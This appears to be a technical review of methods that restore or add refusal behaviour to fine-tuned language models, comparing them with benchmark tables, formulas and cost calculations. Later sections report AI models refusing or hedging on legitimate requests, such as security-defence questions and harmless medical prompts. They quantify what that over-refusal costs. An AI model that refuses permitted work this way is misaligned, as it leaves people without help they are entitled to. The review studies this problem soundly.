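
| Model | Before training | No refusals added | 100 added | 500 | 1,000 | 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.0% | 12.5% | 26.0% | 18.8% | 15.2% | 12.2% |
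| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.3% | 23.5% | 18.9% | 15.1% | 12.5% | 11.8% |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.2% | 26.0% | 15.5% | 14.2% | 13.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.2% | 20.2% | 16.1% | 14.9% | 13.8% | 13.1% |

In three of the models, adding 2,500 refusals, just 1.2% of the data, brought the rate of harmful output back to about its original level or below. In Llama 2, however, adding 100 refusals doubled the rate, and adding 2,500 only brought it back to the level seen with no added refusals. Nothing about the method explains why a few refusals would make a model more harmful, so variation between training runs may be responsible.

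The share of refusals needed differs widely between datasets. In their telecom study, Djuhera and colleagues added 2,500 refusals to about 480,000 training questions from TeleData, a share of 0.5%. Llama 2's rate of harmful replies to telecom prompts fell from 28.0% to 5.5%, and its accuracy on telecom questions did not fall. The refusals came from Bianchi's general collection, and adding some about telecom brought no notable further gain.

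Adding too few safety examples has little effect, however. In *Safe LoRA*, Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024) added only ten to Alpaca's 50,000 examples, and the share of harmful requests that Llama 2 answered without a refusal phrase fell only from 86.7% to 80%. They present this as a weakness of the method, but their safety examples made up about 0.02% of the data, and Bianchi and colleagues had recommended 3%.

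### When the safety data contain few refusals

Paramkusham also mixed safety data into domain training, but this made the aligned models more vulnerable to attack than ordinary domain training did. The attack success rate was 9.6 percentage points higher on average across Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The largest increase was 44.7 points, for Gemma trained on healthcare data.

The added examples are the most likely reason. Paramkusham took them from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of conversations in which people marked the better of two replies, and trained the models on the preferred replies. Most of these are helpful answers to ordinary questions, not refusals. Paramkusham also trained a LoRA adapter on these replies alone and attached it to each original model. Gemma's attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 24.5%, and Llama's from 8.5% to 10.5%. TinyLlama, which had refused none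 of the attacks, improved slightly, from 100% to 88%. The replies seem to contain enough refusals to help a model that has none, but too few to preserve the refusals of a model that already rejects nearly every attack.

The other differences between the two studies explain less. Too little safety data cannot be the problem, because it made up 30% of the healthcare mixture, compared with 0.5% for TeleData. In the legal and financial runs, the models with safety data also trained on more than four times as many domain examples as the ordinary ones, which might have weakened refusals further. But the largest rise occurred in the healthcare runs, which used the same 9,502 medical examples with and without the safety data.

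Paramkusham's models were also much smaller than the telecom ones and had lost fewer refusals to begin with, so the method had less to repair. The keyword judge may have missed refusals phrased in HH-RLHF's conversational style. Results also varied widely between runs, with attack success rates of 2.0%, 15.0% and 69.5% for three Gemma models trained on the financial mixture with different random seeds. A direct test would repeat the runs with Bianchi's refusals in place of the HH-RLHF replies.

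Two other remedies in the study drew on the same collection. One was a round of preference training after the domain training, which changed the attack success rate by only 0.1 points on average because the model learned almost nothing from the pairs of better and worse replies. The loss in this kind of training is $-\ln \sigma(m)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $m$ measures how much more the model has come to favour the better reply over the worse one. The loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ when $m$ is zero, and in the training logs it stayed at about that value throughout.

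For the other remedy, Paramkusham added half of the HH-RLHF adapter's update to the domain update. The attack success rate rose by 1.3 points, and Gemma's truthfulness score fell by a further 0.04. An earlier version of the code had raised the attack success rate by 9.1 points because it combined the adapters' thin matrices separately. Leaving out scaling factors, the two calculations are

$$B_dA_d + \lambda B_sA_s \qquad\text{and}\qquad (B_d+\lambda B_s)(A_d+\lambda A_s)$$

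where $d$ marks the domain adapter, $s$ the safety adapter and $\lambda$ is 0.5. Multiplying out the second expression gives the safety update a weight of $\lambda^2 = 0.25$ instead of 0.5. It also adds two products, $B_dA_s$ and $B_sA_d$, that neither adapter learned. A developer who merges adapters should therefore check which of the two calculations the software performs.

### Constraining the update

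Other training-time methods limit how the company's examples can move the weights. One example is the penalty on changes to a reply's first few tokens that Qi and colleagues tested. Another is gradient surgery, which compares the gradient of the company's loss, $g$, with the gradient of a loss on refusal examples, $s$. If the two conflict, so that $g\cdot s<0$, training uses

$$g' = g - \frac{g\cdot s}{s\cdot s}\,s$$

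which removes the part of the step that would weaken refusals. Training can still bend towards damage later, but gradient surgery is less exposed to this problem if it recalculates $s$ as it goes.

Seth and colleagues compared training-time methods on the same models and tests. Gradient surgery, which they list together with a method called Vaccine, raised the average refusal rate of the legal version of Llama 3.1 8B from 51.9% to 93.6%. The model also scored 10.1 points higher on a law exam than it did after ordinary training. But seven other methods, including LISA, TAR and AsFT, were barely better than training with no defence, and they did not carry over between model families, with average refusal rates staying at 22% or below. Each result comes from a single run, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

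A company with no safety data can instead leave out the training examples that would change the model's weights most. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured the gradient size of each example in the Dolly dataset and trained models on different groups of 3,000 examples. The table gives attack success rates on AdvBench.

| Model | Before training | Largest gradients | Random | Middling gradients |
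|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.1% | 18.4% | 12.7% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2% | 15.1% | 9.8% | 4.9% |

Training on the examples with the smallest gradients preserved safety even better, but the models scored 0.8 to 1.9 points lower on their tasks. The random group is a fair comparison because it has the same number of examples. The drawback is that the company trains on only a fifth of its data.

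Bach and colleagues report that the examples with large gradients tend to have short answers, such as a category label, which differ sharply from a chat model's usual style. This is hard to reconcile with Cao and colleagues' finding that medical exam questions left refusals intact while open-ended instructions weakened them. A company should therefore measure the gradients rather than assume that short answers are more dangerous.

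### Safe LoRA

Safe LoRA edits the LoRA update after training and needs no data at all. It compares two versions of the original model, one from before the maker's alignment training and one from after, such as Meta's base and chat versions of Llama 2. For each layer that LoRA changed, it works as follows:

1. Subtract the base model's weights from the aligned model's. The difference, $V = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{base}}$, shows where alignment training moved the weights.
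2. Calculate $C = VV^{\top}/\lVert V\rVert_F$, where $\lVert V\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of $V$'s squared entries. Multiplying an update by $C$ keeps mainly the part that lies in the directions alignment training used.
3. Compare the company's update $\Delta W$ with its filtered version $C\Delta W$ by calculating the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\rho = \frac{\langle \Delta W,\; C\Delta W\rangle}{\lVert \Delta W\rVert_F\,\lVert C\Delta W\rVert_F}$$

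4. If $\rho$ is below a threshold $\tau$, replace $\Delta W$ with $C\Delta W$. Otherwise leave the layer alone.

Suppose a layer has two outputs and alignment training changed only the first, so that $C$ keeps the first and erases the second. If fine-tuning changes the outputs' weights by 0.3 and 0.4, the filtered update is 0.3 and 0, and the cosine between the original and filtered updates is $0.09/(0.5\times0.3)=0.6$. With a threshold of 0.7, Safe LoRA uses the filtered update, which discards the change of 0.4 even if the company's task needed it. With a threshold of 0.35, it keeps both changes.

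Hsu and colleagues describe $C$ as a fast approximation to a true projection, $V(V^{\top}V)^{-1}V^{\top}$, which takes about 250 times as long to calculate. But the relevant matrices in Llama 2 7B are square, and if a square $V$ has an inverse, the true projection is the identity matrix, which changes nothing. Yet on Alpaca the slow version repaired the model almost as well as the fast one, with harmfulness scores of 1.06 and 1.05 on a scale from 1 to 5. Perhaps $V$ was so close to having no inverse that rounding errors changed the result. Either way, the method may work for a different reason than the geometry suggests. A useful control would be to delete the update entirely in the same layers and see whether refusals recover as well.

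The choice of $V$ is also open to question. $V$ contains everything the maker taught the model after pre-training, including how to follow instructions, and Ponkshe and colleagues dispute that such a difference isolates safety.

Safe LoRA can still work well in practice. After Llama 2 was trained on Alpaca, Safe LoRA cut its average harmfulness score from 2.25 to 1.09, close to the original 1.06. After training on chat summaries, it cut the share of harmful requests that the model answered without a refusal phrase from 9.7% to 3.9%, without making the summaries worse. Training on the same summaries had barely affected this rate in Llama 3 8B, and Safe LoRA lowered it only from 7.3% to 7.0%, while the score for summary quality fell by 1.4 points.

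### SafeMERGE and the telecom trials

SafeMERGE keeps the first three steps and changes the last. When a layer falls below the threshold, the method blends its update with one from a safe adapter instead of filtering it:

$$\Delta W_{\text{new}} = \alpha\,\Delta W + (1-\alpha)\,\Delta W_{\text{safe}}$$

The company makes the safe adapter by training the original aligned model only on refusals, and can reuse it for every later customisation of that model. If the safe adapter in the example above changes the two outputs by 0.2 and −0.1, the blended update with $\alpha=0.8$ is 0.28 and 0.30, which keeps most of the change from task training. The best results came with $\alpha$ between 0.6 and 0.9.

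The cosine test depends on an update's direction, not its size. When Djuhera and colleagues instead chose layers by how far their weights had moved, Llama 3.1's score in school mathematics fell from 78.2% to 42.1%, and the model was still about twice as harmful as with the cosine test.

On the medical questions, SafeMERGE reduced harmful replies to between 8.1% and 11.1% in the four models, compared with between 10.7% and 19.5% for Safe LoRA. SafeMERGE's accuracy on the task was never more than 0.4 points below the unrepaired model's.

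The telecom study compared both methods with mixing in refusals. The table gives the share of harmful replies to TeleHarm's 125 telecom prompts. The last two rows are the published models that had undergone continued pre-training.

| Telecom model | Maker's version | Unrepaired | Refusals mixed in | Safe LoRA | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, TeleData | 2.3% | 28.0% | 5.5% | 6.5% | 3.5% |
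| Llama 3.1 8B, TeleData | 5.5% | 22.0% | 6.5% | 7.2% | 5.2% |
| Qwen2 7B, TeleData | 7.0% | 26.0% | 8.2% | 9.5% | 6.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, telecom version | 6.5% | 43.8% | 13.9% | 17.5% | 9.4% |
| Gemma 2B, telecom version | 5.5% | 50.0% | 12.7% | 14.4% | 8.7% |

All three methods removed most of the damage. Across the nine models the team fine-tuned itself, accuracy on telecom questions fell by at most 2.5 points with Safe LoRA, 1.5 with added refusals and 0.7 with SafeMERGE. The ranking of the methods is less certain than the overall improvement. For Llama 2, the difference between 3.5% and 6.5% is about four replies out of 125. SafeMERGE's own developers ran the trials, and they tuned its threshold and blending weight for the best balance of safety and accuracy. A company that chooses these settings on one set of prompts should measure the result on another.

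Accuracy on telecom or medical questions also does not show whether a repaired model has started to refuse harmless requests. The developers of SPECTRA, a rival method, later tested SafeMERGE on other models and found that it raised their refusal rate on harmless instructions by 11 to 19 percentage points. If this result holds generally, SafeMERGE reduces usefulness far more than its accuracy scores suggest.

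### Task arithmetic in a clinical assistant

Task arithmetic applies one correction to the whole model. The company takes two copies of a model, one with extra safety training and one without, and adds the difference between them to its own weights:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{custom}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{safe}} - \theta_{\text{ref}})$$

This takes seconds, but the strength $\alpha$ has to be chosen carefully. When Seth and colleagues applied the correction at full strength to their clinical assistant, its refusal rate fell to 13.5%, far below that of the damaged model they were trying to repair. Its accuracy on medical exam questions fell to 20.7%, worse than guessing among four options.

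They then tuned each method separately. At a strength of 0.2, task arithmetic recovered about half of the lost refusals.

| Version of the clinical assistant | HarmBench refusals | AdvBench refusals | Medical exam accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before medical training | 87.0% | 96.0% | 52.5% |
| After medical training | 57.5% | 81.5% | 50.6% |
| Task arithmetic, strength 0.2 | 72.0% | 86.5% | 50.0% |
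| RESTA | 60.0% | 76.5% | 46.5% |
| SafeMERGE | 72.0% | 92.0% | 53.1% |

RESTA is a variant that subtracts a direction associated with harmful answers. Here it lowered accuracy and one of the two refusal rates. It also did poorly in the SafeMERGE trials, where models treated with it kept only 11% to 37% of the accuracy they had gained from medical training. SafeMERGE gave the best balance here, but the repaired assistant still complied with more than a quarter of HarmBench's requests. It clearly refused the question about taking controlled drugs without recording it, which the damaged model had answered with a stock sentence.

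### SPECTRA

SPECTRA, Chhabra and colleagues' method, strengthens a customised model's weakened refusal signal by editing its weights, without training. It uses the refusal direction $r$ of the original aligned model, which had worked better in their medical Llama than the recalculated direction.

The method first runs a set of harmful prompts through the customised model and records the outputs of one weight matrix $W$. It then finds the few directions that account for most of those outputs. A matrix $\Pi$ extracts the part of any output that lies along these directions. The new weights are

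$$W' = W + \alpha\, r\,r^{\top}\Pi W$$

To see the effect, take any input $x$ and call the old output $h = Wx$. The new output is

$$h' = h + \alpha\,(r^{\top}\Pi h)\,r$$

The edit therefore adds a push along the refusal direction, in proportion to the number in brackets. A negative number makes a refusal less likely. Harmful prompts should give a large number because $\Pi$ came from harmful prompts, but the algebra does not guarantee a small number for harmless ones, so Chhabra and colleagues measured it. At the last token of the prompt, the edit acted much more strongly on harmful prompts than on harmless ones when they used the original model's refusal direction, but only slightly more strongly when they used the customised model's own.

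The team repaired five published models. The first two results columns give attack success rates before and after the repair. The first column covers harmful requests from the model's own profession, and the second covers an automated attack on general requests. The last column gives the percentage-point change in the share of 1,000 harmless Alpaca instructions that the model refused.

| Model | Requests from its profession | Automated attack | Harmless requests refused |
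|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medical | 28.8% → 11.6% | 31% → 6% | +0.2 |
| Llama 2, legal | 17.0% → 6.5% | 66% → 43% | −0.8 |
| Llama 2, financial | 8.5% → 7.1% | 62% → 47% | +0.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B, medical | 20.0% → 5.4% | 36% → 0% | +0.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, financial | 71.8% → 7.0% | 66% → 1% | +1.3 |

SPECTRA reduced harmful answers to professional requests in four of the five models without using any professional safety data. In the financial Llama, the reduction was about two of 142 prompts, which could easily be chance. The financial Gemma was the only model that often answered plain, general harmful requests before the repair. It answered 21% of them, and SPECTRA cut that to zero. The financial Gemma's accuracy on one reading test fell from 91% to 86%, while the models' scores on professional questions mostly stayed within a few points.

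The legal and financial Llama models belong to the AdaptLLM series that Cisco audited. Both refused all 100 plain requests even before the repair, so their developers probably started from Meta's aligned version. Cisco had left unclear whether they did.

SPECTRA's rate of false refusals is notably low. On the same harmless Alpaca instructions, SafeMERGE raised the false refusal rate by 15 points on average, and a simple form of activation steering raised it by 94, so the model refused nearly everything. But these instructions are ordinary requests, such as writing a poem. A pharmacist's question about a lethal dose is a harder test, because it resembles the prompts from which SPECTRA builds $\Pi$. The team also tuned the strength and the number of directions separately for each model, so a company would probably have to do the same.

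### Unlearning and a refusal rate of 0.99

Unlearning methods train the finished model again, this time to make certain answers less likely. The company supplies harmful answers to suppress and harmless ones to keep. A common version, negative preference optimization, minimises

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\left(1+\left(\frac{P_\theta(y\mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

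where $y$ is a harmful answer to request $x$, $P_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability under the model before unlearning, and $\beta$ controls how quickly the pressure fades. The loss falls as the harmful answer becomes less probable. Nothing in the formula specifies what the model should write instead, so the harmless examples have to keep the rest of its behaviour intact.

This method produced the highest refusal rates in the comparison by Seth and colleagues. The table gives the average over their seven benchmarks.

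| Model and training data | Before training | After training | Task arithmetic | Gradient surgery | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 0.803 | 0.775 | 0.967 | 0.937 | 0.937 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, legal | 0.803 | 0.519 | 0.728 | 0.936 | 0.828 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, code | 0.803 | 0.511 | 0.711 | 0.950 | 0.986 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, code | 0.781 | 0.136 | 0.680 | 0.890 | 0.991 |

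The best method differs from row to row. Task arithmetic did best where training had done little damage, gradient surgery on the legal data, and unlearning on code.

The repaired model's average score was 0.991, compared with 0.781 for the original, so it refuses far more than its maker trained it to. It may have learned to recognise harmful requests that the original missed, or it may refuse almost anything that sounds alarming. Seth and colleagues acknowledge that the average cannot distinguish these cases. All seven tests count a refusal as correct, so a model that refused every message would score 1.000. Their library measures refusals of harmless but alarming prompts separately and leaves them out of this average. Cui and colleagues found that models that refuse more toxic prompts generally refuse more harmless ones too, which gives some reason to suspect that the repaired model does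 the same.

As an invented example, suppose a hospital's assistant receives 10,000 questions a day, of which ten are harmful. The original model refuses eight of the ten, along with 2% of the harmless questions. A repaired model refuses all ten, but also 20% of the harmless questions. Each day it refuses two more harmful questions and about 1,800 more harmless ones. A model with a reported refusal rate of 0.99 on harmful questions could still refuse this many harmless ones.

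A model with a high refusal rate may also have lost ability. One repair method in the comparison, SCRUB, reduced a model's score in school mathematics to zero. Seth and colleagues had complete ability scores only for the mathematics and legal versions of the larger Llama, so the two highest refusal rates, both on code, lack that check. They also cite evidence that light fine-tuning can restore behaviour that unlearning had suppressed. A company that updates its model regularly would need to test it after each update, and perhaps repeat the unlearning.

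### Steering the model as it writes

The oldest of these ideas leaves the weights alone and changes the model's choice of words. DExperts, which Alisa Liu and colleagues introduced in 2021, was designed to reduce toxic text. It ran two small models alongside the main one. The "expert" had trained on non-toxic text and the "anti-expert" on toxic text. At each step the system adjusted the main model's scores for every possible next token:

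$$z' = z + \alpha\,(z^{+} - z^{-})$$

Here $z$ holds the main model's scores, and $z^{+}$ and $z^{-}$ hold the scores of the expert and the anti-expert. Words the anti-expert favoured became less likely. The system had to run all three models for every token it generated.

Newer methods let a general aligned model guide a specialist one in a similar way, but this can unexpectedly lower measured accuracy. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026) reports a test in which Qwen3 8B guided Mathstral, a mathematics model. Accuracy on school mathematics fell from 79.0% to 27.7%, but 84.8% of the replies marked wrong contained the correct answer. Mathstral had solved the problem and would have stopped there, but Qwen3 8B favours longer replies, so its guidance made Mathstral continue. The scoring program then took a later, incorrect number as the answer. The accuracy figure overstates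 the harm for a person reading the reply, who might still find the right answer, but a company whose software reads the output automatically would have the same problem as the scoring program.

The effect on accuracy was hard to predict. A Llama model suppressed Mathstral's stopping signal as often as Qwen did, yet accuracy fell only to 76.1%. Methods that intervene only when the specialist model has low confidence can also miss harmful answers, because the model can produce them with high confidence.

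*Activation steering* avoids the stopping problem by changing the model's internal activations instead of its token scores. In CREST, a version developed by Gan and colleagues, the specialist model first writes a short trial reply. The system sets the strength of the steering according to how dangerous that reply looks. It then adds a safety direction from a general aligned model to the specialist's activations for the first part of the real answer. Because the two models arrange their activations differently, a one-time calculation is needed to translate between them. CREST scored up to 22.2% higher on safety tests than rival methods. It improved the safety of coding and mathematics models, and mainly preserved that of a medical model that was already well aligned.

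Seth and colleagues also found that steering helped their lending assistant, but strong steering in the model's later layers severely damaged its loan decisions. They therefore steered gently in the early layers, after repairing the weights.

| Measure | After training | Weights repaired | Repaired and steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 87.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| Fair-lending prompts refused | 0.0% | 4.2% | 8.3% |
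| Fair-lending replies that gave a protected trait as a reason | 95.8% | 91.7% | 83.3% |
| Quality of loan decisions (score) | 0.524 | 0.616 | 0.622 |

The assistant now refused more ordinary harmful requests than the original model had (91.5%) and made better loan decisions. But it still gave a discriminatory reason in five of six replies to the fair-lending prompts, compared with two of three for the original.

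## Trials of teaching a model the safety rules of its domain

The original model refused only 8.3% of the fair-lending prompts, apparently because its maker had not taught it fair-lending rules. Restoring the original model's refusals therefore could not have made the lending assistant follow those rules.

Other aligned models have similar gaps. In *PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct complied with only 0.6% of the general harmful requests in AdvBench, but its replies to harmful financial requests from GUARDSET-X averaged 4.3 on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5. Some of the financial requests use tricks to get round refusals, so this contrast overstates the gap in the model's knowledge of professional rules. Bian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested such knowledge more directly by writing 12,000 questions on medical ethics and patient safety in China. Qwen 2.5-32B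 answered 42.7% correctly, and fine-tuning on the same collection raised accuracy to 50.8% at best.

A specialist model also has to answer questions that a general assistant might refuse. A pharmacist needs to know which dose of a drug is lethal, and a security team needs to know how malware survives a restart. Making the model more likely to refuse every kind of request would make it less useful to them. Training in professional rules therefore has to teach the model to refuse requests that break those rules while still answering questions that professionals need to ask.

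### Nine hundred medical refusals

*MedSafetyBench* (Han, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) was the first trial in medicine, and used models that are now obsolete. The team collected 1,800 requests that break the American Medical Association's principles of ethics, such as asking how a doctor could pressure a patient into unnecessary surgery. GPT-4 wrote a short refusal for each. The team kept half of these pairs for testing and fine-tuned three medical models on the other half. They also trained some copies of the models on 900 general refusals from Bianchi's collection, and others on both sets together.

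GPT-3.5 then scored the models' replies from 1 (refuses) to 5 (complies fully). The table shows the change in average score. The medical rows cover the requests that GPT-4 wrote, which contain more jargon than the rest.

| Model | Test requests | 900 general refusals | 900 medical refusals | Both sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medalpaca 7B | General | −1.93 | −2.08 | −2.55 |
| Medalpaca 7B | Medical | −1.05 | −1.44 | −1.63 |
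| Medalpaca 13B | General | −0.60 | −1.67 | −2.33 |
| Medalpaca 13B | Medical | −0.74 | −1.41 | −1.72 |
| Meditron 7B | General | −1.66 | −1.87 | −1.83 |
| Meditron 7B | Medical | −1.57 | −1.99 | −1.95 |

Medical refusals worked better than general ones on both medical and general requests. Knowledge of medical ethics cannot easily explain the improvement on general requests. The medical refusals, written by GPT-4, may have been clearer or more uniform than the general ones, which an older model had written.

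According to Han and colleagues, none of these medical models had any prior safety training. After training on both sets, their average scores were within about 0.05 of those of Meta's aligned Llama 2 models of the same size. The trial shows that a few hundred examples can teach a medical model with no safety training to refuse, but not whether they improve a model that already refuses well.

Accuracy on four sets of medical exam questions stayed about the same after training. But all the training examples were refusals, and the team did not test with harmless requests. Some of the examples were also debatable. When 25 doctors each reviewed 25 of the requests, they found no ethical violation in 9% of cases. One request was for humorous comparisons between a patient's symptoms and fictional characters.

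Unlike this trial, a later one measured whether safety training made models overcautious with harmless prompts. In *Balancing Safety and Helpfulness in Healthcare AI Assistants through Iterative Preference Alignment*, Nghiem, Panda and colleagues (2025) used medical prompts from CARES, split roughly equally into four groups from harmless to severely harmful. Each model judged its own replies, and preference training then taught it to favour those it had judged appropriate. After one round, the safety score of Meditron-8B, a medical version of Llama 3.1, rose from 0.57 to 0.81, but the share of harmless prompts that it refused or answered only with caution rose from 17% to 79%.

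This problem is hard to see in the safety score because only a quarter of the prompts are harmless. A model that refused every prompt would lose points only on that quarter and score about 0.75, only slightly below Meditron-8B's 0.81. The other models changed less. Mistral 7B's score, for example, rose from 0.56 to 0.60, while its rate of refusing or hedging on harmless prompts rose from 17% to 23%.

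### From a written policy to a training signal

Professions usually write down their rules long before anyone collects examples of a model following them. PolicyAlign, which Wu and colleagues developed at Alibaba and two universities, starts from the written rules:

1. The developer rewrites a professional code as instructions to a model. Wu and colleagues used the American Medical Association's principles, the American Bar Association's rules of conduct and the CFA Institute's code for investment professionals.
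2. A strong model reads the policy and invents requests that would violate it.
3. The model being trained answers each request twice, once with the policy in its prompt and once without. The method keeps the requests for which the policy makes the most difference.
4. The model answers the remaining requests again without the policy. At every token, training moves its probabilities towards those that a slowly updated copy of the same model produces *with* the policy in view.

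For step 3, the method calculates

$$s(x)=\bar\ell_\theta(y_S\mid x)-\bar\ell_\theta(y_T\mid x)$$

where $y_S$ is the answer without the policy, $y_T$ is the answer with it, and $\bar\ell_\theta$ is the average log-probability per token that the model assigns to an answer when it cannot see the policy. A high score means that the model strongly prefers its usual answer to the one that follows the policy.

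Step 4 minimises the divergence

$$\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,\hat y_{<t})\,\big\Vert\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,\hat y_{<t},C)\big)$$

Here $C$ is the policy, $\hat y_{<t}$ is the answer so far, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the copy that is given the policy. Suppose the model opens with an answer 60% of the time and a refusal 40% of the time, while the copy's rates are 5% and 95%. The divergence at that token is $0.6\ln(0.6/0.05)+0.4\ln(0.4/0.95)\approx1.14$, and training reduces it by making the refusal more likely. Where the policy makes no difference, the divergence is zero and produces no gradient to change the weights.

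With PolicyAlign, the model learns from its own replies, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on the same policy would teach it to copy another model's safe answers, including their style. Learning from its own replies fits the finding by Fraser and colleagues that self-written answers do much less damage. The table compares the two methods on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Measure | Original | Ordinary fine-tuning | PolicyAlign |
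|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless financial requests answered | 99.9% | 85.6% | 99.3% |
| Accuracy on questions about company finances | 42.0% | 35.3% | 42.0% |
| Accuracy on medical exam questions | 58.9% | 46.0% | 57.3% |

PolicyAlign also produced the least harmful replies of the methods tested. In law, the average harmfulness score on GUARDSET-X fell from 3.94 to 2.08, and the model still answered 98.5% of harmless legal requests. In finance, the score fell from 4.29 to 2.21 on GUARDSET-X and from 1.93 to 1.13 on TRIDENT. In medicine, it fell from 1.75 to 1.10 on MedSafetyBench.

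The GUARDSET-X scores are still high. An average of 2.21 is what a model would get if it answered 30% of the requests in full and refused the rest. The medical result is easier to achieve than it looks, because MedSafetyBench tests the same ethical principles that the policy contained.

The harmless financial requests were probably easy too, as the original model answered nearly all of them. The drop in answers to harmless requests was clearer on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. After PolicyAlign training on a general safety policy, the same Qwen model answered 88.8% of these prompts, down from 94.4%. It answered 81.6% after ordinary fine-tuning and 85.2% with the policy in its prompt. PolicyAlign may have done better than the prompt because it trains only on forbidden requests, so the model does not copy the extra caution that a policy causes on harmless ones.

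### Forbidden requests and their lawful twins

Pairing each forbidden request with a legitimate one that differs only in the forbidden part measures over-refusal more precisely. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (December 1, 2026) describes training two of NVIDIA's open-weight Nemotron models with tests of this kind. Scale built both the training and the tests, and this is its own account of them.

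One test covers *profiling*, which means sorting people by traits that the model guesses, such as religion or national origin. An employer is allowed to ask a model to rank job candidates by interview score, but asking which of them are probably foreign-born is profiling. Scale wrote 260 profiling requests and a lawful version of each with the profiling part removed. A model that has learned the rule would refuse only the profiling request, while one that reacts to the subject of hiring would refuse both.

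Scale trained the model Nemotron 3.5 Bolt by reinforcement learning, which took 27 GPU-hours and cost about $186.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Profiling requests declined | 8% | 59% |
| Lawful twins completed | 99.8% | 99.8% |

Bolt also declined 54% of profiling requests in tenant screening and enforcement, two areas left out of the training data. Scale found slightly more refusals of harmless requests on a separate over-refusal benchmark.

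The second trial used a smaller model, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, and the FORTRESS benchmark, which has 500 dangerous prompts and 500 harmless look-alikes. The dangerous prompts often disguise their purpose, for example by presenting a planned attack as a training exercise. Scale first fine-tuned Lightning on dangerous, borderline and harmless prompts, then continued with reasoning examples and preference training. When the model reasoned before answering, its risk score fell from 25.8 to 15.3, and its over-refusal rate rose from 8.0% to 12.5%. The first stage alone had cut the risk score to 20.8 without adding refusals. With reasoning switched off, the finished model's risk score was 38.1, so a company that turns reasoning off to save money would lose more safety than the training added.

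In pairs, each request is still either forbidden or allowed, but many professional questions are neither. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) therefore uses three versions of each task: a harmless one, a malicious one, and one whose purpose is unclear. For unclear cases, *Health-ORSC-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures "safe completion", in which a model gives useful general guidance but leaves out details that would enable harm.

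### What an added refusal costs

Whether Lightning's extra refusals are worthwhile depends on who uses it. A hypothetical service might receive 100,000 requests a day, of which 100 are dangerous, 2,000 are harmless but resemble dangerous ones, and the rest raise no concern. This example assumes that the risk score is the percentage of dangerous requests the model answers, and that FORTRESS represents both the dangerous requests and the harmless ones that resemble them.

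| Version of Lightning | Dangerous requests answered | Harmless look-alikes refused |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.8 | 160 |
| After the first stage | 20.8 | 160 |
| After all stages | 15.3 | 250 |

The whole programme prevents about 10 harmful answers a day and costs 90 legitimate ones. In general, the number of legitimate answers lost for each harmful one prevented is

$$R=\frac{\lambda\,\Delta_r}{\pi\,\Delta_h}$$

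where $\lambda$ is the share of look-alikes in the traffic, $\pi$ is the share of harmful requests, $\Delta_r$ is the rise in over-refusal and $\Delta_h$ is the fall in harmful compliance. Here $R$ is $(0.02\times0.045)/(0.001\times0.105)\approx8.6$. If dangerous requests were ten times rarer, it would be 86.

The training is worthwhile if one harmful answer does more damage than $R$ wrongful refusals. Help with a violent attack easily meets that condition. Suppose instead that the service gives tax advice, and that a harmful answer does about five times as much damage as a refusal that sends a customer elsewhere. Preventing 10.5 harmful answers then makes up for 52.5 wrongful refusals, but the training adds 90. The company would do better to stop after the first stage, which provides nearly half the benefit with no measured increase in wrongful refusals. The later stages add 16 wrongful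 refusals for each harmful answer they prevent.

The training does far more damage when it makes a model refuse or hedge on ordinary harmless requests. The harmless prompts for Meditron-8B include questions such as what doctors consider before referring a patient to a specialist. If 10 of every 1,000 questions to a hospital's assistant were harmful, the training would prevent at most 10 harmful answers, but the assistant would refuse or hedge on about 610 more of the 990 harmless questions than before.

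Even the profiling result leaves some doubt. If 100 of 10,000 hiring tasks involved profiling, Bolt's training would prevent 51 acts of profiling. But with only 260 twins, the test could have missed a one-percentage-point increase in refusals of lawful tasks, which would mean 99 more refusals among the other 9,900 tasks. A company that handles many such tasks would need thousands of twins to measure an increase that small.

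### Over-refusal in security and medicine

General assistants can refuse legitimate requests from security specialists. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests from a competition in which student teams defend computer networks against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but three models refused 12.2% of them, including 43.8% of those about system hardening, which means closing weaknesses before an attacker finds them. These figures include vague replies as well as outright refusals, and the models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old.

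Telling the models that the work was authorised did not reduce refusals. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of those that did not. Removing the mention lowered the refusal rate from 21.8% to 13.7%, although some of that fall could be chance if the team reran only the refused requests. Attackers often claim to be authorised too, so a model may have learned to distrust the claim. A security company may therefore have to train the model on legitimate examples, since stating in the system instructions that the work is authorised could increase refusals.

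In medicine, refusal rates range from almost zero to almost 100%. *HealMed* (2026) reports that four commercial models each explicitly refused at most 0.44% of open-ended medical questions. In *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), Claude Opus 5 refused 10 of 610 mental-health conversations, mostly about psychiatric medication or in a clinician's voice.

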